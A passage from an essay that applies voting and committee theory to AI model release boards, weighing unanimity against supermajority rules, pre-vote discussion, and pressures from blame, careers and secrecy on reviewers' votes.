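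However, these results all measure loss at the reviewers' own caution level. Suppose the reviewers have a caution level of 0.5 but the public's is 0.9, and the developer adopts unanimity to reassure the public. Measured at the public's caution level, the average loss is then 0.104 under unanimity, compared with 0.082 under majority rule, 0.068 with four approvals required, and only 0.05 if every model were blocked. Unanimity is the worst of the three rules in equilibrium because relaxed reviewers use their colleagues' approvals to justify passing models that the public would want stopped. If those reviewers instead voted on their signals, the loss under unanimity would be only 0.043, about half that under majority rule. Costinot and Kartik's result allows for small differences in caution among the people involved, but it does not hold for large ones.

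### Graded evidence and conclusive warnings

A real reviewer's evidence is rarely just clear or worrying. Duggan and Martinelli let each juror's signal take any value along a scale. Translated to a release board, each reviewer has a score, with higher scores more typical of safe models, and she approves if her score is above a cutoff. At the equilibrium cutoff, a pivotal reviewer is exactly indifferent:

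(approval ratio)ᵏ⁻¹ × (rejection ratio)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (her own score's ratio) = q/(1 − q).

Each ratio compares how likely the event is for a safe model with how likely it is for a dangerous one, and the prior is even. The approval ratio is above 1 and the rejection ratio is below 1. Raising k by one replaces a rejection with an approval, which raises the left-hand side, so the cutoff must stay the same or fall. This is the most general form of the claim, and it doesn't depend on particular numbers.

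Duggan and Martinelli also find a condition under which unanimity gives a worse mixture of convictions than lower thresholds do, with more innocent people convicted for each guilty one. In the two-signal model, this result holds against every supermajority rule. But their theorem assumes that a juror with strong enough evidence of guilt would convict if deciding alone. On the cautious board, no reviewer would release a model on her own signal, so the theorem does not apply. Unanimity gives that board the best mixture of the three rules in the table.

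One of their examples shows how wasteful unanimity can be. Scores follow an exponential distribution, and safe models score twice as high on average as dangerous ones. A very high score therefore comes close to proving that a model is safe, while even the lowest score only halves the odds that it is. At a caution level of 0.9, their formulas give a dangerous-release rate of 0.31% and a safe-release rate of 5.6% under unanimity for a board of any size, even a single reviewer. On a board of five, the average loss is 0.0486 under unanimity but 0.0433 if the board requires only two approvals, because two highly reassured reviewers are strong evidence that the model is safe.

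Conclusive evidence of danger, by contrast, favours giving each reviewer a veto. Suppose that each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding proof of danger in a dangerous model and never finds it in a safe one. A reviewer who finds proof rejects the model however many colleagues approve, because proof outweighs any number of reviews that found nothing. A board of five that requires unanimity then releases every safe model and 7.8% of dangerous ones, and the share of dangerous models released falls towards zero as the board grows.

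Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, explain the contrast in general terms. When a decision needs k votes out of n, the outcome depends on the k-th most favourable signal, which under unanimity is the least favourable one on the board. A large unanimous board can therefore approach certainty only if the worst signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence against approval. For a board of fixed size, they add, neither of two neighbouring thresholds is usually more informative for every purpose, and choosing between them means reducing one of the two errors while increasing the other. Duggan and Martinelli (1999), in a later version of their paper, give an example in which the bias of unanimity reverses and note that its error may vanish in large juries.

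The pivotal argument therefore has force for release boards when a warning is inconclusive. SecureBio's finding about an early variant of Astra was such a warning, and a reviewer could reasonably have let her colleagues' evidence outweigh it. The argument has almost no force when a warning is close to proof, such as a demonstration that the finished product gives working help with a weapon.

### Reviewers with different roles

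The argument so far assumes that all board members follow the same voting strategy. They need not, and Ryan notes that in McLennan's analysis the best equilibrium may be one in which members use different strategies.

Suppose that under the five-vote rule one reviewer always approves, and everyone knows it. Release then depends on all four of the others approving. If one of these four has a warning, her vote decides the outcome when the other three have clear signals. Clear signals then outnumber warnings by two, the odds are 5.4, and she rejects. If she has a clear signal instead, the odds are 29.6 and she approves, so all four follow their signals. The fifth reviewer has no reason to change either. If she has a warning and her vote decides, the other four have clear signals, and odds of 12.7 justify approving. A second reviewer would not also always approve, because if she had a warning,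 there would be only three informative approvals against it, and odds of 5.4 are too low to justify approving.

This unequal equilibrium releases 0.81% of dangerous models and 24% of safe ones. Its average loss is 0.0416, slightly better than the symmetric equilibrium's 0.0426 but worse than that of signal voting with four approvals required. The three-vote rule has a similar equilibrium, in which two reviewers always reject and the other three follow their signals. It releases 2.7% of dangerous models and 34% of safe ones, with a loss of 0.045. In both cases, some reviewers vote the same way whatever their signals, which moves the board's effective threshold closer to a good one.

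Nobody outside the board could tell a reviewer who always approves for this reason from one who has stopped reading the reports. The arrangement also requires everyone to know who will always approve, which is hard to settle without discussion. And it resembles a much worse equilibrium. Duggan and Martinelli point out that whenever the threshold is below n, it is an equilibrium for everyone to convict regardless of the evidence. If all five reviewers on a four-vote board approve every model, no single rejection can stop a release, so no reviewer has a reason to reject. Under unanimity this is not an equilibrium on the cautious board, because each reviewer could block a release alone, and one who had seen a warning would do so.

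## The view that discussion before the vote removes the problem

The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote without talking to one another. Real boards meet and talk, and a reviewer who can ask her colleagues what they found doesn't need to infer it from their votes. Feddersen accepted this about his own result. He said in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) that if jurors tell one another everything, no private information remains and the voting rule stops mattering.

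*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) uses a similar idea. It adds two features of real trials to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. It shows that with either feature, jurors acting on their own evidence is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then does better than any other rule at avoiding mistaken verdicts.

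### A straw poll

In Coughlan's version of discussion, jurors take a secret, non-binding vote and see the totals before they vote for real. On the five-person board, each reviewer would report whether her signal was clear or a warning, and everyone would learn how many of the five were clear. Since all five have a caution level of 0.9, they all want to release the model if four or five signals are clear and to block it otherwise. The final vote is unanimous either way, so thresholds of three, four and five give the same decisions. Under each, the board releases 3.1% of dangerous models and 52.8% of safe ones.

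Nobody on this board has a reason to lie in the poll. The reviewers all want exactly the same thing, so one who reported a warning as an all-clear could only push her colleagues into a decision she would think wrong.

However, the poll question has to be which way each reviewer's evidence points. If the question were whether each reviewer would release the model on her evidence alone, all five would always say no.

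Honest discussion also removes most of the extra caution that unanimity gave this board. Dangerous releases rise from 0.41% to 3.1%. The reviewers are better off by their own standards, since the average loss falls from 0.043 to 0.037. But a developer that chose unanimity to stop dangerous models may be disappointed, because no reviewer wants to use her veto once she knows that the other four signals are clear. In this example, discussion makes the three thresholds equally good.

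The benefit is clearer for the less cautious board, whose reviewers think the two errors are equally bad. If they share their signals, they release whenever at least three signals are clear, even under unanimity. The share of dangerous systems released falls from 17.8% to 16.3%, the share of safe systems released rises from 51.2% to 83.7%, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reversal disappears.

### Mistrials and second reviews

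Coughlan also models what happens when a jury cannot agree. In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit (Povilonis 2026, *Nonunanimous Aquittals*). Otherwise the jury is hung and the case ends in a mistrial, after which prosecutors can usually try it again. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model instead counts every failure to convict as an acquittal.

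If a split jury leads to a mistrial, a juror who holds out against eleven votes to convict sends the case to another jury instead of freeing the defendant, so she risks less by standing by her doubts. Her vote can also matter when the other eleven want to acquit, because a vote to convict would block the acquittal. She can therefore no longer assume that, if her vote matters, everyone else must have seen evidence of guilt.

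The nearest equivalent for a release board is to send the model back for more tests. Suppose that release needs all five votes, and that a failed vote leads to tests that settle whether the model is safe. Delay costs nothing if the model is dangerous. If it is safe, delay costs some fraction f of what blocking it for good would cost. A reviewer with a warning whose four colleagues all have clear signals faces odds of 12.7 to 1 that the model is safe. If rejection meant a permanent block, she would approve, since she requires odds of only 9. If rejection means more tests, she does better to reject as long as

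f < 9 ÷ 12.7 = 0.71.

If her own signal is also clear, the odds are 69 to 1, and she approves as long as f is above 9/69, or 0.13. Between the two thresholds, she should vote with her signal, even under unanimity. If the loss from delay is below 0.13, she should ask for the tests even when all five signals are clear, which is reasonable if the tests are conclusive.

Unlike the new jury in a retrial, a board conducting a second review can use what it learned in the first. If it doesn't, a developer can improve a dangerous model's chances of approval by resubmitting it. Suppose a board requires four approvals, and its reviewers get new signals at each submission and ignore the old ones. A dangerous model with a 3.1% chance of passing at the first attempt then has a 27% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

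The board could prevent this by requiring unanimity in both directions, as is required of most American juries. If all five reviewers had to agree either to release a model or to block it permanently, and they repeated the review with new signals until they did, every final decision would rest on five matching signals. Under signal voting, the board would eventually release 98.6% of safe models and only 1.4% of dangerous ones. But it would need almost six rounds of review on average, and it could hardly find six independent sets of evidence about one model.

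*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep collecting information before it decides. At each date, members vote to adopt one of two options or to continue. Rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. On a release board, three reviewers anxious about a launch date could end testing under a three-vote rule, but under unanimity they would have to persuade the other two. This is a better argument for unanimity than the straw poll, although the developer has to wait longer for the more accurate decision.

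### When reviewers differ in caution

The straw poll works because the reviewers have the same aims. Small differences in caution do not stop it from working, because every reviewer with a caution level between about 0.70 and 0.927 wants four clear signals. Once they have pooled their evidence, a reviewer who thinks a dangerous release is three times as bad as a blocked safe one will agree with a reviewer who thinks it is twelve times as bad. Larger differences can stop the poll from working, and so can small ones if the evidence is finely graded.

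Suppose a board of five reviewers must approve a release unanimously. One reviewer has a caution level of 0.95 and needs five clear signals. Her four colleagues have a caution level of 0.9 and need four. One colleague holds the only warning. If the colleague reports it, the cautious reviewer will put the chance of safety at 92.7% and veto the release. If the colleague claims that her signal was clear, the cautious reviewer will believe that all five were clear and approve. The colleague needs only four clear signals to favor release, so she gains by hiding the warning.

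She also takes no risk by lying, because she can still veto the release if someone else turns out to have had a warning too. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, identify this as the special defect of unanimity. A member can exaggerate the case for action during the discussion, hear the others' reports, and still stop the action if she no longer wants it.

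If one colleague always hid her warnings and the others believed her, the board would release a model whenever the other four signals were clear. The share of dangerous models released would rise from 0.24% under honest discussion to 0.81%. But a cautious reviewer who understood her colleagues' incentives would stop believing any of them. The board would then vote as though nobody had spoken, and in one equilibrium it would release 0.43% of dangerous models and 18.8% of safe ones. Both 0.81% and 0.43% are far below the 3.1% of dangerous models released by a board that discusses honestly and requires four approvals. Hidden warnings make unanimity less safe, but in this example they leave most of its protection in place.

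A lower threshold encourages a different lie. If the same board requires only four approvals, the four colleagues can release a model without the cautious reviewer. Suppose her signal is clear and one of theirs is a warning. If she tells the truth, they will release the model, which she doesn't want, so she claims to have seen a warning too. Austen-Smith and Feddersen report Coughlan's earlier general result that no voting rule can guarantee that all members tell the truth when their preferences differ and everyone knows how they differ.

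The cautious reviewer's colleagues can respond by ignoring her. They then release the model only if all four of their own signals are clear, and 0.81% of dangerous models get through. The board loses her evidence, but the other four can still be honest with one another.

#### Not knowing how cautious the others are

Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that majority rule can do better when members are unsure of one another's preferences. In their example, adapted to a release board, three reviewers decide by majority. A strict reviewer wants release only if all three signals are clear, and a lenient one wants it if at least one is clear. Each reviewer knows her own type and thinks each colleague is strict with probability h.

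Consider a lenient reviewer with a warning who is tempted to report a clear signal. The lie changes the outcome in two cases:

- Both colleagues are strict and both have clear signals. The lie persuades them to release the model, which she wants.
- Both colleagues are lenient and both have warnings. The lie persuades them to release a model about which all three signals were warnings, which she does not want.

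The second case deters her if it is likely enough. She does best to tell the truth when

((1 − h)/h)² ≥ p(1 − p) ÷ [p³ + (1 − p)³].

With p at 0.7, this holds if h is at most 0.57. By the same reasoning, a strict reviewer with a clear signal tells the truth if h is at least 0.43. Honest discussion is therefore an equilibrium if h, the chance that a colleague is strict, is between 0.43 and 0.57. With signals of accuracy 0.9, the range widens to between 0.26 and 0.74, because people with good information expect their colleagues to have seen the same thing. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) reaches a related conclusion for groups whose members may also hold different beliefs. Truthful discussion is possible in such groups only if members of every type are optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences.

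Under unanimity, the second case disappears because the lenient reviewer could veto the release herself, leaving only the case in which lying helps. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, for committees of any size, fully honest discussion is an equilibrium under unanimity only if everyone knows that the members would always agree once they had pooled their evidence. If a committee can be fully honest under unanimity, it can also be fully honest under any other threshold.

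They conclude, surprisingly, that members should not have to declare their biases before a discussion. On a release board, requiring each reviewer to say in advance how cautious she is would remove the uncertainty that helps keep people honest. Their theorem also complicates Justice Douglas's argument that jurors who need every vote will keep talking. A jury that must be unanimous may well talk for longer, but its members may have more reason to mislead one another.

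#### Evidence that colleagues can check

The theorem assumes that nobody can verify what a colleague reports. Release boards often can, because reviewers can hand over their test results. If reviewers can withhold a result but cannot invent one, then under unanimity the cautious reviewer can treat silence as a warning. Reviewers then gain nothing by hiding a warning, and everyone with a reassuring result has a reason to show it.

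The same policy fails on the mixed board if release needs only four approvals. The cautious reviewer could withhold a clear result and let her colleagues count it as a warning, which would block a release she opposes. Under unanimity, she doesn't need to do this because she can veto the release. Unanimity can therefore encourage honesty better when evidence is checkable, which reverses the ranking. A developer could use this by having reviewers circulate their raw results before they meet. Circulating results would help less with an expert's overall impression that a safeguard is weak, because colleagues can't check it.

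### What free discussion can achieve under each threshold

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) model voters who may lie and may want different things. They allow any form of discussion before the vote and ask which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, where an outcome is a complete plan that gives the chance of release for every combination of signals and preferences. They find that all thresholds except the two extremes support exactly the same set of outcomes. On a board of five, thresholds of two, three and four approvals are therefore equivalent. The extremes are five, where one reviewer can block a release, and one, where a single reviewer can force it. Each extreme supports only outcomes that are also possible under the intermediate thresholds, and sometimes not all of them.

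The proof is short:

1. Take any outcome that the board can reach under some threshold, after some kind of discussion.
2. Let the members report what they know, work out which decision the outcome prescribes, and all vote for that decision.
3. If the board requires two, three or four approvals, a single dissenter cannot change a vote of five to nothing, so nobody gains by voting differently.
4. Whether a member wants to report honestly depends on how her report affects the decision, and this is the same under all three thresholds.

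Under a five-vote rule, the third step fails whenever the plan prescribes release, because any one reviewer can veto it. Gerardi and Yariv also show that a single round of public statements is enough for the intermediate thresholds.

One of their examples shows what discussion adds. Applied to a release board, it has four reviewers, each with a signal, either clear or a warning, that is right 75% of the time. Two reviewers want release if at least two of the four signals are clear, and the other two want at least three. If release needs two approvals, there is an equilibrium without discussion in which the first three reviewers follow their signals and the fourth, one of the stricter pair, always rejects. The model is then released whenever at least two of the first three signals are clear. If release needs three approvals, the board can get the same decisions only if the fourth reviewer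 always approves. She won't approve when her own signal is a warning, because her vote then decides the outcome only when two signals are clear, and she wants at least three. After discussion, all four can vote with the majority of the first three signals, and the board gets the same decisions under either threshold.

Under the theorem, boards with different thresholds have the same set of possible outcomes, but they can still make different decisions because that set is large. On the cautious five-person board, it includes releasing a model only when four signals are clear. It also includes outcomes in which the reviewers ignore what they hear and vote together, either to release every model or to block every model. The theorem does not rule out a board moving from one of these outcomes to another when the developer lowers its threshold from four to three.

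Unanimity excludes the worst of these plans, since a reviewer with a warning would veto a plan to release every model. A board that requires unanimity can carry out a plan only if every reviewer still finds release worthwhile given her own signal and the fact that the plan calls for release. This condition also excludes some reasonable plans. For example, the mixed board could not agree to ignore its cautious member and release whenever the other four signals were clear. If she had a warning, she would put the chance of safety at 92.7%, below the 95% she requires, and veto the release.

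Gerardi and Yariv's equivalence depends on people voting for decisions they dislike because their votes make no difference. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* identifies this as the central feature of the proof. Gerardi and Yariv illustrate its importance with an example in which nine of twelve jurors want to acquit, three want to convict, and none has any evidence to share. If all twelve are willing to vote together, any verdict is an equilibrium under every threshold from two to eleven. If each juror instead refuses to cast a vote that could only hurt her, the verdict depends on the threshold, and the jury convicts when conviction needs three votes or fewer and acquits when it needs four or more.

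They recover the equivalence under two conditions. Whatever signal a member has seen, her colleagues' possible signals must include some that would persuade her to favour release and some that would persuade her to oppose it. Her own signal must also sometimes change her mind. The board whose members all have a caution level of 0.9 meets both conditions. A reviewer with a caution level of 0.95 fails the first, because four clear signals from her colleagues would not persuade her to release a model once she had seen a warning. The result is therefore less secure for boards that include someone much more cautious than the rest, and developers may have good reasons to appoint such a person.

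### Discussion in the laboratory

The theory leaves open whether people tell the truth when they have a reason not to. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested this with groups that decided by simple majority, by two-thirds majority or unanimously. They also varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests and whether they could communicate before voting. Without communication, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, in the directions the theory predicts. Communication significantly reduced these differences and improved the groups' decisions in every setting. Participants addressed the whole group and consistently revealed their private information, and what they said predicted the group's final choice well.

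This is good evidence for the view that discussion matters more than the threshold. It also suggests that people may lie less in practice than Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem might lead readers to expect, since the theorem shows only that full honesty is not an equilibrium. But the differences between the rules shrank rather than disappeared, and the participants had no employer or launch date to worry about.

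*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports an earlier experiment that found less complete honesty. Groups of three or six people decided by majority or unanimity, with and without a straw poll like Coughlan's. According to Gerardi and Yariv, participants tended to reveal their information in the poll, but not as fully as Coughlan's theory predicts. Gerardi and Yariv also describe an experiment by Blinder and Morgan in which groups discussed a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem. Groups that had to be unanimous took about as long to decide as those that used majority rule, which does not support the prediction that stricter rules lengthen deliberation.

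Even a little dishonesty can substantially raise the board's average loss if colleagues take every report at face value. Suppose that reviewers on the cautious five-person board report one warning signal in ten as clear, perhaps because they are afraid to speak up, and then vote with the group. The board still releases a model when it counts four clear reports. It now releases 6.6% of dangerous models, up from 3.1%, and 59% of safe ones. The average loss rises from 0.037 to 0.050, the same as if the board blocked every model.

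## The view that reviewers respond to blame and careers

A reviewer may read a warning correctly but report it as an all-clear because she is afraid to speak up. The earlier models leave out the personal consequences she fears. Economists have added such consequences to the voting model, and the predictions depend heavily on who judges the reviewer and what they can see.

### The outcome and the vote itself

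By approving rather than rejecting, a reviewer gains

(chance of being pivotal × her stake in release when pivotal) + personal benefit of approving.

The part in brackets concerns the outcome and shrinks as her chance of deciding the outcome falls, but the personal benefit, which may be negative, does not shrink. For example, an angry manager can blame her for voting to reject a model that would have been rejected anyway.

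The table gives the chances that a reviewer's vote is pivotal in the running example when the other four follow their signals. The last two columns show what a reviewer gains by approving if she cares only about the outcome.

| Approvals required | Pivotal if the model is safe | Pivotal if it is dangerous | Gain from approving on a clear signal | Gain from approving on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
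| 3 of 5 | 26% | 26% | −0.053 | −0.159 |
| 4 of 5 | 41% | 7.6% | 0.008 | −0.035 |
| 5 of 5 | 24% | 0.8% | 0.015 | 0.002 |

Under the four-vote rule, a reviewer with a clear signal has a 31% chance of casting the deciding vote. When she does, the model is safe with probability 0.927, and releasing it is worth 0.927 × 0.1 − 0.073 × 0.9, or 0.027. Multiplying this by the 31% chance gives her approval an expected value of 0.0084, less than 1% of the 0.9 she would lose from a dangerous release. If approving would harm her personally by more than that, she will reject a model that she would like the board to release. A reviewer with a warning needs a larger personal incentive to approve, worth about 4% of the loss from a dangerous release.

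The personal part matters more on bigger boards. If a board of 25 requires 14 approvals, a reviewer's chance of being pivotal is 4.3% for a safe model and 0.8% for a dangerous one, and approving on a clear signal gains her only 0.0009. If she knows her vote cannot change the result, only the personal part affects her choice. This is a problem for Gerardi and Yariv's result on discussion, in which members all vote for the agreed decision because no single vote can change the result. A reviewer with even a slight fear of blame would vote against the model herself and leave her colleagues to approve it.

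However, a reviewer who gave thousands of lives their full weight would care far more about a 1% chance of preventing a disaster than about her career. This view therefore also depends on the psychological claim that people feel likely harm to themselves much more strongly than a small chance of preventing harm to strangers.

### Pressure to approve

Reviewers who work for the developer depend on it for pay and promotion, and the developer may also choose who sits on the board. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, quote a former regional Federal Reserve bank president who sat on the committee that sets American interest rates. He thought that a young, ambitious bank president with a family to feed would oppose the Federal Reserve governors less firmly. They also cite the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who hesitated to object at the White House meetings on the 1961 Bay of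 Pigs invasion because he thought it might seem presumptuous for a professor to contradict the heads of major government institutions.

Launch dates can add to this, as they did for some of the NASA engineers who heard their chairman talk about the schedule.

Shares in the company work differently because a reviewer who owns them gains from a release however she voted. They therefore belong in the outcome part of the formula, where they lower her caution level. If release is worth an extra g to her whether or not the model is safe, her caution level falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − g. In the running example, she would still want at least four clear signals out of five unless g reached 0.2, twice her loss from a blocked safe release. Shares could instead make her more careful if she expected a disaster to ruin the company.

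Pressure from management also makes unanimous approval harder to interpret. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, studies the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. His explanation is that a ruler who controlled the court would produce exactly that vote. Applied to a release board, suppose that management dictates all five votes with probability λ, whatever the evidence, and that reviewers otherwise follow their signals. Five approvals then multiply the odds of safety by

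[(1 − λ)p⁵ + λ] ÷ [(1 − λ)(1 − p)⁵ + λ].

Without pressure, the factor is 69. If λ is 1.2%, the factor falls to 12.7, the same as for four approvals and one rejection. If λ is 10%, it falls to 2.5. A single dissent is reassuring in this model because it shows that management did not control the whole board.

The result depends on pressure swaying either every reviewer or none, but management could pressure four reviewers and leave the fifth alone. Reviewers can also be unanimous for innocent reasons, as they usually were at NASA.

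### Blame for a release that goes wrong

Reviewers also have reasons to reject. After the blood-pressure drug Posicor caused more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out members of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's advisory committee according to how they had voted. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) builds a model around this example. If a committee approves something harmful, every member suffers a loss C, and those who voted for it suffer an additional loss K. If the committee rejects, nobody finds out whether it was right. A mistake in blocking an AI model would similarly go unnoticed, unless the developer later released the model and it caused no harm.

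In their model, a member approves only if

W × P(pivotal and safe) − C × P(pivotal and dangerous) ≥ K × P(released and dangerous),

where W is the gain from a good approval, and she works out each probability from her own signal. The left side is the outcome part of her payoff and the right side is the blame she expects. She can be blamed for a release that her vote did not decide, so the right side does not depend only on her chance of being pivotal.

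The running example sets W at 0.1 and C at 0.9. Under the four-vote rule, a reviewer who approves on a clear signal has a 2.5% chance of having backed a dangerous release. Signal voting breaks down once K exceeds 0.33, meaning that she fears the blame more than about a third as much as the disaster. If reviewers fear both equally, there is one equilibrium in which everyone always rejects and another in which reviewers with clear signals approve about 73% of the time. In the second, the board releases 0.9% of dangerous models but only 20% of safe ones.

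Under unanimity, a reviewer cannot leave approval to others, because no model is released without her vote. Blame therefore adds to her loss from a dangerous release and raises her caution level from 0.9 to 0.947. Reviewers are then no longer tempted to approve despite a warning, and they go back to following their signals. The board's average loss, excluding blame, is 0.043, slightly below the 0.044 of the four-vote rule, which was the better rule when there was no blame. Fear of blame can thus make a veto more attractive, even on a board where the veto would otherwise block too many safe models.

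Midjord and colleagues agree with the pivotal-voting theorists on one point, that a higher threshold makes each member more willing to approve, or at least no less willing. This is because she learns more from being pivotal, and the committee is less likely to release something she could be blamed for.

The effect of blame on a large committee depends on whether its members could all be misled together. If their signals are independent, then under majority rule a small enough K does no damage, because the chance of a mistaken approval shrinks as fast as the chance of being pivotal. But if all the members rely on the same science, and that science may be wrong, the chance of a mistaken approval stops shrinking while the chance of being pivotal continues towards zero. A large enough committee then rejects almost everything, however small the blame. This seems a realistic worry for a release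 board whose members all read results from the same tests.

Some evidence comes from drug panels, where Midjord and colleagues estimated that each additional member lowers the likelihood that any given member votes for approval by 1.3%, a fall of 30% from the smallest panel to the largest. They used a simple regression, and the agency may have convened larger panels for more doubtful drugs, which could also explain the fall.

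A reviewer can also be blamed for opposing a model that turns out well. Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek (2017), in *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*, add this second kind of blame, which changes the prediction. With independent signals, any mix of the two makes a large committee approve too often. If the shared science may be wrong, the committee can approve or reject too often, depending on which kind of blame is heavier.

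The running example suggests why opposing a release is risky. Under the four-vote rule, a reviewer who rejects on a warning is overruled only if all four of her colleagues had clear signals. In that case the model is safe 93% of the time, so her recorded dissent will usually look mistaken even though she reported her evidence correctly.

Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer find that rewarding members whose votes prove right is generally not enough to make a large committee pool its information well. The reward has to vary with both the committee's decision and whether it was correct. A developer would find it difficult to reward a release board's reviewers this way, since nobody may ever learn whether a blocked model was safe.

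### Looking competent

Reviewers can be blamed only after a visible failure, but outsiders may judge them long before anything goes wrong. In Visser and Swank's 2007 model, experts care about the project and about seeming well informed. A smart expert's signal is always right, any other expert's is no better than a coin toss, and none of them knows whether they are smart. They talk before voting. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right.

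Smart members always agree, so any disagreement shows that somebody on the committee is guessing. Every member therefore has a reason to claim after the decision that they all agreed. Visser and Swank call this a united front. They point to the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, where only 8% of votes on policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

The decision also affects members' reputations. To match the running example's accuracy of 0.7, suppose 40% of reviewers are smart and the rest guess. If members pool their signals and release a model when enough are clear, an outsider who sees only the decision should update as follows.

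| Clear signals needed for release | Chance a reviewer is smart, after a release | Chance after a block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 47% | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 56% | 38% |

When release requires four clear signals, a release shows that the reviewers largely agreed, whereas a block could mean that they were split. Reviewers who want to look competent therefore have an incentive to favour release, but only when the standard is stricter than a simple majority. If everyone expects release, the incentive is to block instead. At a developer where nearly every model passes, for example, a block would suggest strong agreement.

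In this example, reputation gives a reviewer only a weak incentive to approve the release. With three clear signals and two warnings, releasing the AI model has an expected loss of 0.2 and raises her reputation by ten percentage points. She would approve it only if being known as smart, rather than as a guesser, mattered to her more than twice as much as avoiding a dangerous release. The theory explains why reviewers hide their disagreements better than it explains why they would approve an AI model they think could kill people.

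It also affects the choice of voting rule. If colleagues can check one another's evidence, Visser and Swank favour unanimity, because it gives control to the member who cares least about her reputation. If they cannot, the best rule depends on who is on the board. Suppose that two of five members hardly care about their reputations and the other three care a lot. Under unanimity, the three exaggerate good news and the other two ignore them, so the board decides on the evidence of two people. Under a three-vote rule, the two hide good news and the three report honestly. The board then has three honest reports, but members who care more about their reputations control the decision.

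These results assume that a reviewer wants to look well informed. Visser and Swank acknowledge that an outside academic on an advisory committee may prefer to be known as an independent thinker, and such a person can benefit from dissenting publicly.

### Secret and recorded votes

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, also studies members who want to impress outsiders, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about high thresholds. When individual votes are secret, members go along with the rule's bias. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often, which makes a conservative rule even more conservative. An earlier version, Levy (2005), adds that the effect disappears when outsiders can see each vote.

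On a release board that required four votes out of five, secret voting would therefore make each reviewer less willing to approve. This contradicts the pivotal argument and differs from the pull towards release in Visser and Swank's model. Different assumptions explain some of the disagreement. Levy assumes that committee members know how able they are and cannot talk before voting, while Visser and Swank assume that members can talk but do not know their own ability. Reviewers on a real board talk and probably have some idea of their own ability, so neither model fits exactly.

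Levy finds that keeping votes secret, combined with the right threshold, may lead to better decisions than publishing them. Laboratory evidence from Fehrler and Hughes (2018), *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation Theory and Experiment*, also counts against full openness. They compared three levels of transparency in committees whose members had career concerns. Transparency made members pool their information less well, both in discussion and in voting, and error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy.

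Publishing transcripts may fail for another reason. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that experts who have to publish their meetings will hold pre-meetings in private. A release board could do the same and finish its debate before the recorded meeting.

A reviewer's incentives also depend on who can see her vote. If only management can see it, she has reason to please management and none to fear public blame. If the public can see it too, fear of being blamed for a harmful release counteracts the pressure to please management. A secret ballot protects her from both pressures, so a developer that wants honest warnings has a good reason to hide individual votes from the executives responsible for the launch, even if it keeps a sealed record for later investigators.

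### When nobody seems decisive

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) provides the best experimental evidence that people weigh personal gain against their chance of being pivotal. Participants could take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. The mice were laboratory surplus that would otherwise have died, but participants learned this only afterwards. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if anyone in the group took the money, all eight mice died. Each person who took the money received €10 whatever the others did.

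In the 2017 version of the paper, Falk and Szech report that 46.0% of the 124 people deciding alone took the money, compared with 58.6% of the 128 people in groups. Every group lost all its mice. The 12.6-percentage-point increase is statistically significant but not enormous, and it occurred even though a decisive person in a group could save eight mice instead of one.

The researchers also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, which is the chance of being pivotal. The share of people who took the money fell by 8.4 percentage points for every ten-point increase in their estimate. Most participants overestimated their influence. Given how often people actually took the money, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2%, but half of the participants put it at 10% or more.

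A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. When participants decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3% kept the money. When participants repeated the choice after learning what had happened, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. Group members seem to have learned how little their own restraint achieved.

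These groups worked like a board with a 1-of-n approval rule, under which a single approval is enough for release. No sensible developer would adopt such a rule openly, but it could arise in practice. If a five-member board requires three approvals and two members always approve, only one of the other three needs to approve, and each of them can tell herself that the model will pass anyway. Under unanimity that excuse is false, because her rejection would stop the release. None of the experiments tested a unanimity rule. The participants, mostly students, also knew exactly what harm they would cause, whereas a reviewer can persuade herself that the model is probably safe.

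In the mouse experiment, about 18% of the group members who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still refused the money. Falk and Szech suggest that they were following a moral rule regardless of the consequences. A few such people on a board would still vote honestly to reject a release even when their votes could not change the result.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer's personal risk depends on what she expects her employer to do, and she may base that expectation on what happens to colleagues. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways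 with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

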